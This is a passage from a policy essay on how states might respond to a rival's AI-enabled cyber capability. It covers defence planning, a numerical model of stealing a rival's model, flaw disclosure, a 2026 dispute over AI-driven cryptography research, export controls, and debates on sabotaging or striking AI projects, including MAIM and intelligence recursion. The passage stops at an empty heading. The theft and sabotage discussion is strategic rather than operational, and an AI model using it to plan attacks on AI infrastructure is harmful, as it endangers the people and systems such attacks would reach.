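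The war in Ukraine shows how much that shortage has mattered. CNAS describes the role of cyberattacks in Russia's 2022 invasion as relatively modest, though many experts had expected it to be decisive. It points out that sophisticated attacks take months of planning and thousands of hours of work. AI can now do some of that work. In tests by Irregular, cited by Just Security, leading models scored almost zero on expert-level offensive tasks until mid-2025 and reached 60% by late autumn.

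Sulmeyer is probably right that more attacks will become possible, but attackers will still find it hard to predict the effects. Defenders can make the effects even harder to predict. For example, if a power company can switch to manual control, an enemy planning an invasion cannot be sure that an attack will cut the power on the planned night.

AI seems to favour attackers for now. It helps both sides find flaws, but an exploit has to work only once, while a patch must go through several people and reach every user. Glasswing gave defenders a much better model than most attackers had, but they still found flaws faster than they could fix them. The balance may shift towards defenders over several years as they remove old flaws from important programs. That is uncertain, because programmers now use AI to write much of their new code, and some experts cited by CSIS warn that more than 10% of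 AI's coding work introduces new vulnerabilities.

### Is defence too slow for a sudden deployment?

A critic might say that defence is the wrong response to a sudden deployment, because it might seem easier to attack the rival's system than to protect ten thousand others. The rival can use the flaw-finding system within days, and the vulnerable computers belong to thousands of banks, utilities and small suppliers. In Red Kraken, the AI opponent won by concentrating on what the lawmakers had left exposed.

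The critic is right that a country can't build most of its defences after the attacks begin. Smith and colleagues report that the players in Robot Insurgency also considered it crucial to develop capabilities and resilience before a crisis. Governments can start without knowing exactly what attacks to expect. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025) recommended stronger infrastructure and careful use of AI in cyber defence, even though the timing and precise capabilities of AI-run attacks were unknown.

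Even a badly prepared country can take useful steps in the first few days. It can disconnect systems that don't need the internet, switch off risky features, check its backups and send engineers to the plants that may need manual control. It should begin with electricity, telecommunications and payments, because many other services depend on them.

Defence also works whoever the attacker is. Separate networks and good backups help against the rival, criminals with a stolen copy of its system, and AI agents that nobody controls. A government can therefore start building defences before it can identify who is behind an attack. If it instead attacks the wrong suspect, it starts a conflict and is still vulnerable.

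Defence is also the least likely of the active responses to provoke the rival, since patching a bank's software takes nothing away from anyone. But a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack, which is one reason the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. If China suddenly disconnected its power grid from outside networks during a crisis over Taiwan, the United States might suspect that it was preparing for war. Building defences steadily in peacetime would cause less alarm than rushing to build them in a crisis.

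### The AGI Rideout strategy

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose a defensive strategy for the whole period before AGI. They want the United States to avoid strategic disaster however the technology develops, and to keep as many options open as possible. The United States would make its AI ecosystem harder to cripple and develop ways to counter its adversaries' new AI-enabled military capabilities, in the hope of deterring attacks.

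*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), a critique published on a blog, describes the proposals in more detail. They include hardening and dispersing AI infrastructure, adding spare capacity and protecting key staff. A new Strategic AI Response Agency and a National Intelligence Center for AI would watch for dangerous military uses of AI and speed up the development of countermeasures, with coordination through the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office. According to the critique, the strategy rejects large-scale preventive attacks on AI infrastructure because they could set off a catastrophic conflict.

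Rideout does not try to win the race to AGI or to slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller object to an all-out race because belief in a huge and lasting first-mover advantage could itself lead to reckless haste or a preventive attack.

According to the critique's summary, a plan based on winning also requires the United States to get to AGI first, benefit quickly, keep its advantage, avoid a preventive attack and cope with the disruption at home. If each of these had an independent 80% chance, all five would happen only about one time in three. Frelinger and Mueller see a different drawback in a halt, because they want to avoid disrupting American technological progress. Resilience would be useful at any speed of development.

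They draw on the Cold War. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, explains the comparison in a similar proposal, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that nuclear peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate after a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Similarly, if a country spreads out its data centres and can keep society running without some of them, a rival has less to gain by bombing or sabotaging them.

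The comparison has a weakness, described in the critique, because nuclear weapons don't improve themselves, whereas a lead in AGI might compound. A country that survives the first shock could therefore only be delaying its defeat. Mazarr thinks such a sudden change is unlikely because he expects AI to improve in many small steps and unevenly across fields. Nobody can yet show that he is right, so it makes sense that his proposal also includes investing enough in AI to avoid falling decisively behind.

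The critique also argues that it is contradictory to doubt that spies could tell when a rival is close to AGI while relying on them to spot dangerous military uses. This objection is less convincing, because a military usually has to test a new weapon and train people to use it, which leaves more traces than a training run in a data centre.

Money and engineers' time may be a more practical problem. According to the critique, Frelinger and Mueller consider Rideout relatively cheap. But spare data centres and new agencies cost money, and engineers who strengthen existing systems have less time to build new ones.

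### Resilience as a competitive advantage

In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Brian Jackson of RAND (2026) argues that spending on resilience need not hold a country back. He compares developing advanced AI to a sprint and using it to the marathon that follows. During the marathon, harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption subtracts from the benefits that countries and companies accumulate. Jackson expects accidents to be a normal part of using AI because people will connect unpredictable systems to already complicated infrastructure.

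Jackson imagines four futures, ranging from a large net benefit to a large net cost. In the two middle ones, benefits and costs are almost equal. He shows that a country that loses the race to advanced AI and adopts it later can still overtake the winner if its costs are just 5% lower than the winner's.

How much this matters depends on how large the costs are. Suppose advanced AI brings each country benefits worth 100 a year, and the runner-up starts two years late with costs 5% lower than the winner's:

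| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly result | Runner-up's yearly result | When the runner-up takes the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | +80 | +81 | 160 years after it starts |
| 96 | +4 | +8.8 | 20 months after it starts |
| 102 | −2 | +3.1 | It is ahead from the start |

If AI turns out to be mostly beneficial, a 5% saving hardly matters. Jackson accepts that resilience would matter less in that case, and that AI incidents so far have caused relatively small losses. His example also holds costs constant, and a winner that used its two years to build better systems might never lose the lead.

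Still, his argument gives countries outside the race a reason to invest in resilience. They can learn from the leaders' mistakes without needing to recover the enormous cost of developing the technology. They also need protection anyway, because accidents and attacks can spread across borders. Jackson finds that the American and Chinese AI strategies both include measures to manage risk, but neither treats those measures as a source of national advantage.

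For a responder, the rival's attacks are one more harm that comes with advanced AI. If the flaw-finding system can close an unprepared country's banks for a week but a prepared country's for only a day, preparation saves six days of business without requiring the country to build a better model.

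## How to divide effort between acquisition and defence

A responder that wants both to acquire the rival's capability and to defend itself has to decide how to divide its effort and which to do first. A model that matches the rival's would speed up the responder's repairs, but the responder stays exposed while it waits for one.

### What acquisition and defence compete for

Skilled people are probably the scarcest resource. An engineer who can tell whether a reported flaw is real can also study a copied model, but can't do both at once. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, is the only federal agency with the staff and skills to test top AI models for dangers and handle an unexpected encryption crisis. If so, the US government would need the same people for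 both jobs.

Computing power also has to be divided, because chips that are training a new model can't search banks' software for flaws at the same time. A government that rents access to someone else's model avoids most of this conflict. Money is easier to find in an emergency than people or chips, but leaders' attention is hard to find. A president who meets every day about a plan to steal the rival's model has less time to press power companies to make repairs.

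Acquisition and defence can conflict over whether to repair a software flaw. A spy breaking into the rival's laboratory needs an unrepaired flaw in software that the laboratory uses. If the responder's banks use the same software, repairing the flaw protects the banks but may shut out the spy.

Acquisition and defence can also help each other, because a responder can use a model that matches its rival's to find flaws in its own systems. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years, while the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. It also found a new way to attack a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system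 in use.

Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the discovery caused defenders very little trouble. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought this was an ideal time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world is still choosing its next generation of standards. If the same attack had appeared after millions of devices used HAWK, their owners would have had to replace HAWK while attackers tried to exploit the flaw.

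### A simple model of the choice

The numbers in this example are only illustrative. Suppose the responder's exposure to attack starts at 100, and it wants to minimise the sum of its exposure at the start of each month over 24 months. If it did nothing, the total would be 2,400. Full effort on defence removes 10% of the remaining exposure each month, and half effort removes 5%. Once the responder has a model that matches the rival's, it puts all its effort into defence and removes 30% a month.

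With defence alone, monthly exposure starts at 100 and falls by 10% each month. If the responder instead spends the first six months only on acquisition, exposure stays at 100 a month and totals 600 before the first repair. Monthly exposure then falls quickly, and the remaining 18 months add about 333 to the total.

| Plan | Total exposure over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Defence alone | 920 |
| Acquisition first, taking 4 months | 733 |
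| Acquisition first, taking 6 months | 933 |
| Even split, with the model ready after 7 months | 836 |
| Even split, with the model ready after 12 months | 1,097 |

Acquiring the model first is better than defence alone only if the acquisition takes less than about 5.9 months. A two-month delay makes the best plan in the table slightly worse than never acquiring the model.

The value of an even split depends on how much extra effort speeds up acquisition. If six months of acquisition consists mostly of work, such as building and training a model, halving the staff might double the time to twelve months, which would make the split the worst plan. If the six months consist mostly of waiting for a contract, a delivery of chips or a spy's opportunity, halving the staff might add only a month, and the split would beat both defence alone and a six-month acquisition. Leaders should therefore ask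 whoever runs the acquisition how long it would take with the full staff and with half of it.

The 30% is the most doubtful number. Maintainers patched flaws much more slowly than Anthropic reported them, so a better model may mainly lengthen the queue of unpatched flaws. If the matching model raised the rate of repair only to 15% a month, acquiring it in four months would give a total of 1,041, and the responder would have done better without it. The responder would break even at a rate of about 19%.

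The model also assumes that acquisition succeeds. If the responder spends four months trying to steal the rival's AI model, fails, and only then starts on defence, its total is 1,278. With these numbers, the theft is worth attempting only if it has at least roughly a two-in-three chance of success.

Other simplifications make acquisition look worse than it may be. The rival's system does not improve during the two years, and the responder gets no benefit from being able to retaliate. A government that wants to match the rival's power as well as repair its own software would give acquisition more weight.

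### When attacks come early

The totals give a month of exposure in the second year the same weight as a month at the start, even though the rival has a reason to attack early, before its targets can make repairs.

Two warnings in 2026 suggested that defenders had little time. In June, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned about AI-powered attacks on advanced systems and said the timeline was "not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August, more than 100 companies, some of which sell AI for cyber defence, wrote in an open letter that there was a "limited window" to strengthen defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). The companies added that AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses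 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Suppose exposure in the first six months does three times as much harm as later exposure:

| Plan | Exposure in first 6 months | Total if those months count three times |
|---|---|---|
| Defence alone | 469 | 1,857 |
| Acquisition first, taking 4 months | 570 | 1,873 |
| Acquisition first, taking 6 months | 600 | 2,133 |
| Even split, model ready after 7 months | 530 | 1,895 |
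| Even split, model ready after 12 months | 530 | 2,157 |
| Defence for 2 months, then acquisition taking 4 months | 514 | 1,812 |

With extra weight on early attacks, defence alone beats every plan that starts work on acquisition at once, but the best plan is to spend two months on defence and then acquire the model. Without that weight, the same delay would have raised the total from 733 to 784. If acquisition takes six months, defence alone is better even than the plan that starts with two months of defence, which has a weighted total of 1,973.

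The case for starting defence early is probably stronger in practice than in the model. Some of the most useful measures, such as taking systems off the internet, are also the quickest, but the model spreads the benefit of defence much more evenly.

### Whom to tell about a flaw

Once the responder starts finding flaws, it has to decide whom to tell. Suppose it finds one in a program that its own banks, its allies and the rival all use. If it tells the vendor, everyone can get a patch, including the rival. The responder then gives up a possible weapon, and if it learned of the flaw by spying, the patch may alert the rival to the spy.

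Warning people about the rival's capability creates the same difficulty, which the players in Cyber Surprise did not resolve. One compromise is to tell people what to do without telling them why. A government can advise utilities to switch off a feature, or ask a vendor to include the fix in a routine update. But attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find what changed, so this hides the flaw only briefly.

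Each ally that learns the secret adds to the risk of a leak. If ten allies each have an independent 5% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. But an ally that knows nothing can't protect itself, and an attack on its banks may spread through suppliers that both countries use. It therefore makes sense to give instructions to many allies but share the supporting evidence with only a few. The Five Eyes did something like this in public when they warned executives to make sure that their defences work under pressure, without naming any AI company.

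Sharing the matching model itself could help an ally more than a list of flaws, because the ally could search for flaws in software that only it uses. American law may prevent this. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, pointed out in October that the administration had not released its framework for AI models, so it was unclear whether companies could share them with foreign governments. An ally that expects to borrow an American model in a crisis needs to know beforehand whether sharing is allowed.

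### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The United States has a formal procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). "Equities" are the interests that different agencies have in the flaw. Under the charter that the White House published in November 2017, the process works roughly as follows:

1. An agency that discovers a flaw unknown to the vendor and the public reports it to a secretariat at the NSA.
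2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies on a review board. They include the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the Treasury and the departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security.
3. Agencies with an interest in the flaw argue for disclosing or keeping it. They consider how many people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying, policing or military operations.
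4. If they can't agree, the board votes. An agency that objects to the result can take the dispute to the National Security Council.
5. If the decision is to disclose, the government normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the government keeps the flaw, the board reviews it again at least once a year.

The board can also choose a middle course, such as giving allies a classified warning or publishing advice that doesn't reveal the flaw.

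One objection is that a government can lose control of the flaws it keeps secret. The NSA knew of a flaw in Microsoft Windows for years and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it. Hackers obtained the tool and published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a patch. In May, the WannaCry attack used it to spread through computers that still lacked the patch, including many in British hospitals.

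Critics also doubt that the process is balanced. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security and privacy researcher Soghoian (2026) writes that the designers meant the process to weigh secrecy against safety but that "the scales are tilted". The NSA runs the secretariat and is one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret. But the departments that represent banks and power companies also have votes, and outsiders can't see enough of the decisions to judge how often those departments win.

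Michael Daniel, who oversaw the process as White House cybersecurity coordinator under President Obama, argues that a flood of AI-discovered flaws requires changes to how the government decides which ones to keep secret (Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*). The scale alone supports his argument, because a board of senior officials can't debate thousands of cases one by one. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, whereas Anthropic alone reported thousands in 2026.

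AI also makes it harder to keep a flaw secret. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance each month of finding a particular flaw independently, or about 22% over a year. If an AI model raises the monthly chance to 15%, the yearly chance becomes about 86%, and the flaw is much less valuable as a secret weapon.

In the opening example, the rival already has such a model, so if the responder's matching model finds a flaw in the banks' software, the rival has quite possibly found it too. The responder should normally get the flaw repaired. The case for keeping a flaw secret is stronger when only the rival uses the software, because disclosing it would protect nobody at home. Disclosing every flaw would also make it harder for a government to learn what the rival was deploying.

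Since September 2021, China has required companies that sell network products there to report flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. An American company that finds a flaw in its own product has no general duty to tell the NSA first, but a dispute in December 2026 raised the possibility of such a duty for a particularly sensitive kind of research.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography

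Much internet encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. If someone finds a much faster way to solve them, no single vendor can patch the weakness, and everyone who uses the method has to switch to another. The main replacement is post-quantum cryptography, which uses different problems chosen to withstand future quantum computers.

Starting in the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. VandeHei reports that the companies had not broken it but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

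On 2 December, the NSA urged operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, although officials saw no immediate threat (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). The next day, *The New York Times* reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

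Reuters' sources said that Google had also paused the research, and that the NSA was considering security clearances for sensitive work and a "first look" at significant findings, as reported in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). On 8 December the NSA pushed back against the reports of a pause and said it wasn't slowing AI, according to Barrett's *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs to* (2026). Exactly what the agency requested is still in dispute.

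In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) confirmed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They also planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument against slowing legitimate research and did not mention a pause.

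Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports delaying publication of discoveries while defenders prepare, but objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust a cryptographic system only after experts have tried hard to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the field.

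Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses within months, which supports her second point. Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Industry leaders and independent experts likewise argue that controls on research would harm national security (Geller, 2026, *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*).

Still, a pause could be useful without giving the NSA a permanent monopoly, if it kept China from stealing a method until most important systems had moved to new encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also thought it right for the government to decide how companies conduct such sensitive work.

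One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. These estimates concern AI in general and may be wrong for cryptography. But if they are roughly right, Chinese researchers could find similar weaknesses before even Anthropic and OpenAI finish migrating their own systems. A pause would then help only if China was more likely to steal the method than to discover it. Faster migration would help in either case, although it can't protect messages that a rival has already recorded and may decrypt later.

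The government's warning shows both the benefit and the risk of partial disclosure. The government did not name a broken algorithm, but companies still acted. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one common type of certificate key in March 2027, and Cloudflare, which protects many websites, moved its target for full migration from 2029 to 2027 (BagheeraAltered (2026), in *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where*). But a rival's experts could also use official guidance to guess what was found. Soghoian describes how Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves, a common basis for encryption.

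Soghoian fears that silence about the secret findings will lead to panic and a rushed upgrade that takes important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk publicly. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. She was writing about a separate set of findings, which Anthropic published on 30 November after showing them privately to several cryptographers. An independent review group assessed them and found no practical threat to the standards in use. Waiting worked there because it ended with a public assessment. No independent group has published one for the secret findings.

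Foreign governments are in a worse position than the American public. Banks in Beijing and Berlin use much of the same encryption as banks in New York, and the proposed rules would let an American spy agency see new weaknesses first. Foreign governments can adopt the new standards, which are public, but they can't check how urgent the danger is. One of Reuters' sources warned that the US government might even classify the work of non-American cryptographers and forbid them to see their own results.

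## Disruption: export controls, sabotage and preventive attack

A responder that cannot match the rival's system or defend against it in time may try to disrupt it. From least to most severe, it can cut off the rival's supplies through export controls and sanctions, secretly sabotage its project, or bomb its data centres. All three work better against a system still in training than one already in use.

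| Measure | System in training | System in use | System already copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls and sanctions | Can slow training if the rival lacks chips | Limit how many more copies the rival can run | Affect only the holders they cover |
| Covert sabotage | Can delay or spoil the work | Can interrupt the system until the rival restores it | Affects only the copies within reach |
| Strikes on data centres | Can destroy the chips and stop the work | Can stop the copies running there | Cannot recall the weights |

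A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. If the rival in the opening example lost its largest data centre, it could restart the flaw-finding system in another within days, though it would run fewer copies for a while.

### Export controls and sanctions

An export control forbids companies to sell certain goods to certain buyers. Sanctions can cut a rival off from banks, investors or cloud computing. A government can impose both without the rival's consent and with little risk of war, but they work slowly because the rival keeps the chips it already has. Suppose it owns 100,000 AI chips, the flaw-finding system runs on 5,000 of them, and training a successor would take 200,000. A complete ban on new chips would delay the successor but leave the present system running.

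The main real-world example of disruption is the US effort to keep advanced chips from China. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of the best AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800 for the Chinese market to stay within the limits. The US government restricted that chip too in October 2023, but DeepSeek still trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s the following year. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, another chip made for China, but agreed to allow sales again that summer. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue.

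China's shortage of computing power is the best evidence that the controls have had an effect. Of the AI computing power installed since 2022, the United States has received about seven times as much as China, according to Epoch AI. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the chip embargo was a bigger problem for his company than money. In December 2025, DeepSeek attributed gaps in its V3.2 model's general knowledge to having used less computing power in training. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Oscar Delaney points out that the shortage might keep China from competing even if it had the same models as the United States.

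The controls did not cause the whole gap, however. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, and nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls.

There is also good evidence that the controls have not kept China from building strong models. In early December 2026, more than four years after the controls began, the best Chinese open-weight model was only 93 days behind the best closed models. Chinese companies have rented chips in other countries, and smugglers have brought more into China. The number smuggled is very uncertain. CNAS researchers estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before.

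Export controls cost the country that imposes them money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge after Washington restricted exports of its H20 chip. The controls also encourage the rival to make its own chips. In 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20 even after Washington had agreed to allow its sale.

The controls have probably limited how much AI China can run more than they have limited the quality of its best models. A limit on quantity would matter in a long economic competition, or in a war in which each side ran millions of copies. It would matter much less for the flaw-finding system, which can do a great deal of harm on a few thousand chips.

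If the United States deploys first, China can respond by withholding different supplies. In April 2025 it restricted exports of seven rare earth elements used in powerful magnets, and in May Ford had to close a Chicago factory for a week. Such measures would probably hurt American carmakers long before they stopped an American AI model. Most smaller countries have no comparable leverage. The Netherlands does, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips.

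### Covert sabotage

Sabotage appeals to governments because it lets them delay a rival's project and deny responsibility. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, give three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development. They say such sabotage has typically happened in wartime, although two of their three examples did not. None of the three involved one great power sabotaging another in peacetime, as an American operation against a Chinese AI project would.

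Secrecy makes sabotage less useful as a warning. A rival that believes its training run failed by accident loses time but has no reason to change its plans, and it may retaliate if it discovers the sabotage. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less.

Sabotage may work only a few times, because the rival learns from each attack. Barnett and Scher worry that each side might eventually fix every vulnerability the other could exploit. They also doubt that slow-moving governments would have the means ready when they needed them. If a leader first asks for options on the day of a hostile deployment, the intelligence service may need another year to prepare them.

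Before approving an operation, leaders should also ask what would happen if it only partly succeeded. A damaged model might behave unpredictably, and a rival in a hurry might deploy it anyway. If the system is already in use, the computers running it may also serve hospitals or payment networks. If the sabotage only interrupts the system, the rival can restore it from a backup.

### Strikes on data centres

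Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, during its conflict with the United States, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. There is no sign that Iran was trying to stop a particular AI system. Doing that would require knowing where the system runs.

In a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes recommends that Washington rehearse deciding whether and how to block a Chinese AGI project. He thinks that in an extreme case the government should consider striking Chinese data centres, even before China has AGI. He also recommends preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. The two options suit different stages, because a strike might stop an unfinished system but not one whose weights China had already stored elsewhere.

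How long a strike delays a project depends partly on how quickly the rival can buy new chips. The United States could probably replace a destroyed data centre sooner than China could, as long as the export controls remained in force. Either country would know who had attacked it. Mueller thinks it is safe to assume that no state could bomb American AI facilities anonymously, and he thinks nuclear weapons do much to deter large attacks on either country.

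### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to prevent a race to superintelligence. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They called the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it.

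*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state would be in danger if a rival alone built superintelligence, whether the rival controlled it or lost control of it. States would therefore threaten to disable such a project, and a rival that expected this would not attempt one. The paper also argues that the world was already approaching this situation, and it proposes ways to make it more stable.

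The argument depends on four premises:

- States can see a rival's bid for dominance.
- They can sabotage it.
- They will credibly threaten to do so.
- The threat will deter the rival.

The flaw-finding system would not justify sabotage under the paper's standard, because it is dangerous but does not let its owner dominate every other state. The debate still matters to a responder that fears the rival's next system.

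### Can states see a bid for dominance?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) objects that countries cannot observe each other's progress as reliably as MAIM requires. Barnett and Scher explain that a rival can notice and disrupt the training of a large new model because it takes many thousands of chips. But if developers can reach a dangerous capability with a little extra training of an existing model, other countries may have no warning.

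Barnett and Scher focus on whether other countries can detect and stop a project before it breaks out, meaning that it secretly advances beyond the level those countries will tolerate. If a breakout takes ten weeks, a rival that needs eight weeks to notice it and four more to act will be two weeks late.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They focus on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, and which they see as the most plausible route to dominance. One critic, David Abecassis, had warned that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give it months or years, long enough for a rival to respond. They add that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM.

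The first answer depends on forecasts that nobody has been able to test. The second is true but doesn't fix the problem with the premise, since a state can't deter what it can't see. A state might also see everything a rival is doing and misunderstand it. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's kind of model will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing could watch the right project and still be surprised by the result.

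Spying on AI projects also creates a security problem. According to Barnett and Scher, a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep out criminals and terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to spy on it and sabotage it. It's hard to imagine a company maintaining that balance, because thieves can also exploit a weakness that one government leaves open for another.

### Can they sabotage it?

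Hendrycks and Khoja have a fairly strong case that states could sabotage a rival's AI project today. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and produce so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. The supply chains for the best chips are fragile, and security at most AI companies is poor. A country could fix some of these weaknesses, but that would take time and money it could have spent on better models.

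Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that sabotage could reach widely enough, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. A saboteur might need to delay only one leading project. But other projects in the same country might continue, and a country that expects attacks can spread its training across many sites.

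This premise is therefore more plausible for a short delay than for a lasting halt. It also becomes less plausible over time if each side improves its defences, as the United States would under the AGI Rideout strategy.

### Will they credibly threaten it?

A threat works only if the rival believes it. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an essay by Wildeford and Delaney, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is an unmistakable red line. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* finds that the original version of MAIM does not meet established conditions for deterrence, including a clearly communicated red line and a believable commitment to respond. A country could also add computing power gradually, so that no single increase seems worth a war.

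Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an intelligence recursion is a red line, and that deterrence can work without a precisely defined one. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, but no one has taken down the American power grid. If talks fail, small acts of sabotage can show the rival where the limit is before anything worse happens.

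The comparison with the power grid is only partly convincing. Everyone can tell when a city has lost its electricity, but engineers at an AI company may disagree about whether their systems now do "all" of the research. A government might therefore cross the line without knowing it, or sabotage a rival because it believed the rival had crossed it. Rivals may also have refrained from attacking the grid because they had other reasons not to want a war.

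Delaney gives reasons both to believe and to doubt a Chinese threat against an American project. Beijing would have much to lose if the United States became dominant, and would be unlikely to trust American promises about what would happen afterwards. But it would also fear American retaliation, and many of its past "final warnings" came to little. If Washington expected another bluff, it might continue the project even though China was serious.

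### Does the threat deter?

Even a believable threat of sabotage may not persuade a country to halt its AI project. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that a country which halts to avoid sabotage loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged. Suppose a country gains 100 by winning the race, spends 10 on trying, and gains nothing by halting. If sabotage merely stops the project, the country does better on average by trying unless sabotage has more than a 90% chance of success. If successful sabotage also caused a further loss of 50, such as damage to the rest of the economy, the threshold would fall to 60%. These numbers are invented, but they show why sabotage that merely stops a project must be almost certain to succeed for the threat of it to deter.

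Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a country that refuses to stop, because the threat makes it spend money on protection and gives it a reason to avoid the most dangerous methods. The country's refusal to negotiate or open its projects to outsiders would also reveal its intentions. They add that MAIM doesn't depend on retaliating or on knowing who carried out an attack, because its purpose is to disable the project before it succeeds.

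This makes the claim easier to defend but more modest. A country might harden its data centres because it wants to dominate its rivals or because those rivals have just announced that they may attack the centres, and it would look equally hostile in either case.

Mazarr worries more that each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia", ready to attack on ambiguous evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja think this danger comes from superintelligence itself, and that agreed ladders of escalation, communication and inspections would reduce it. They are probably right that governments would consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But a public doctrine could still make sabotage seem more normal. MAIM is attractive because rivals are not cooperating, yet its most stable version needs a good deal of cooperation, so a government might adopt the threats without ever obtaining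 the inspections.

Delaney gives rough probabilities for a slightly different version of the argument, in which the United States leads and China makes the threat. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence, a 60% chance that China will then attack effectively enough to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down. The chance that all three happen is about 25%. Adding ten points to each estimate would raise it to 39%, and subtracting ten would lower it to 15%. These estimates are one analyst's judgement, but they show that a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is plausible.

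Delaney thinks the same logic could apply with the roles reversed or with Russia in China's place. Russia may have more reason to attack, because it can't otherwise compete in AI. He also treats whether MAIM will happen and whether it is desirable as separate questions. A forced slowdown might appeal to someone who fears losing control of AI more than war, but it would not appeal to someone who fears nuclear war above all.

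### Who would launch a preventive attack?

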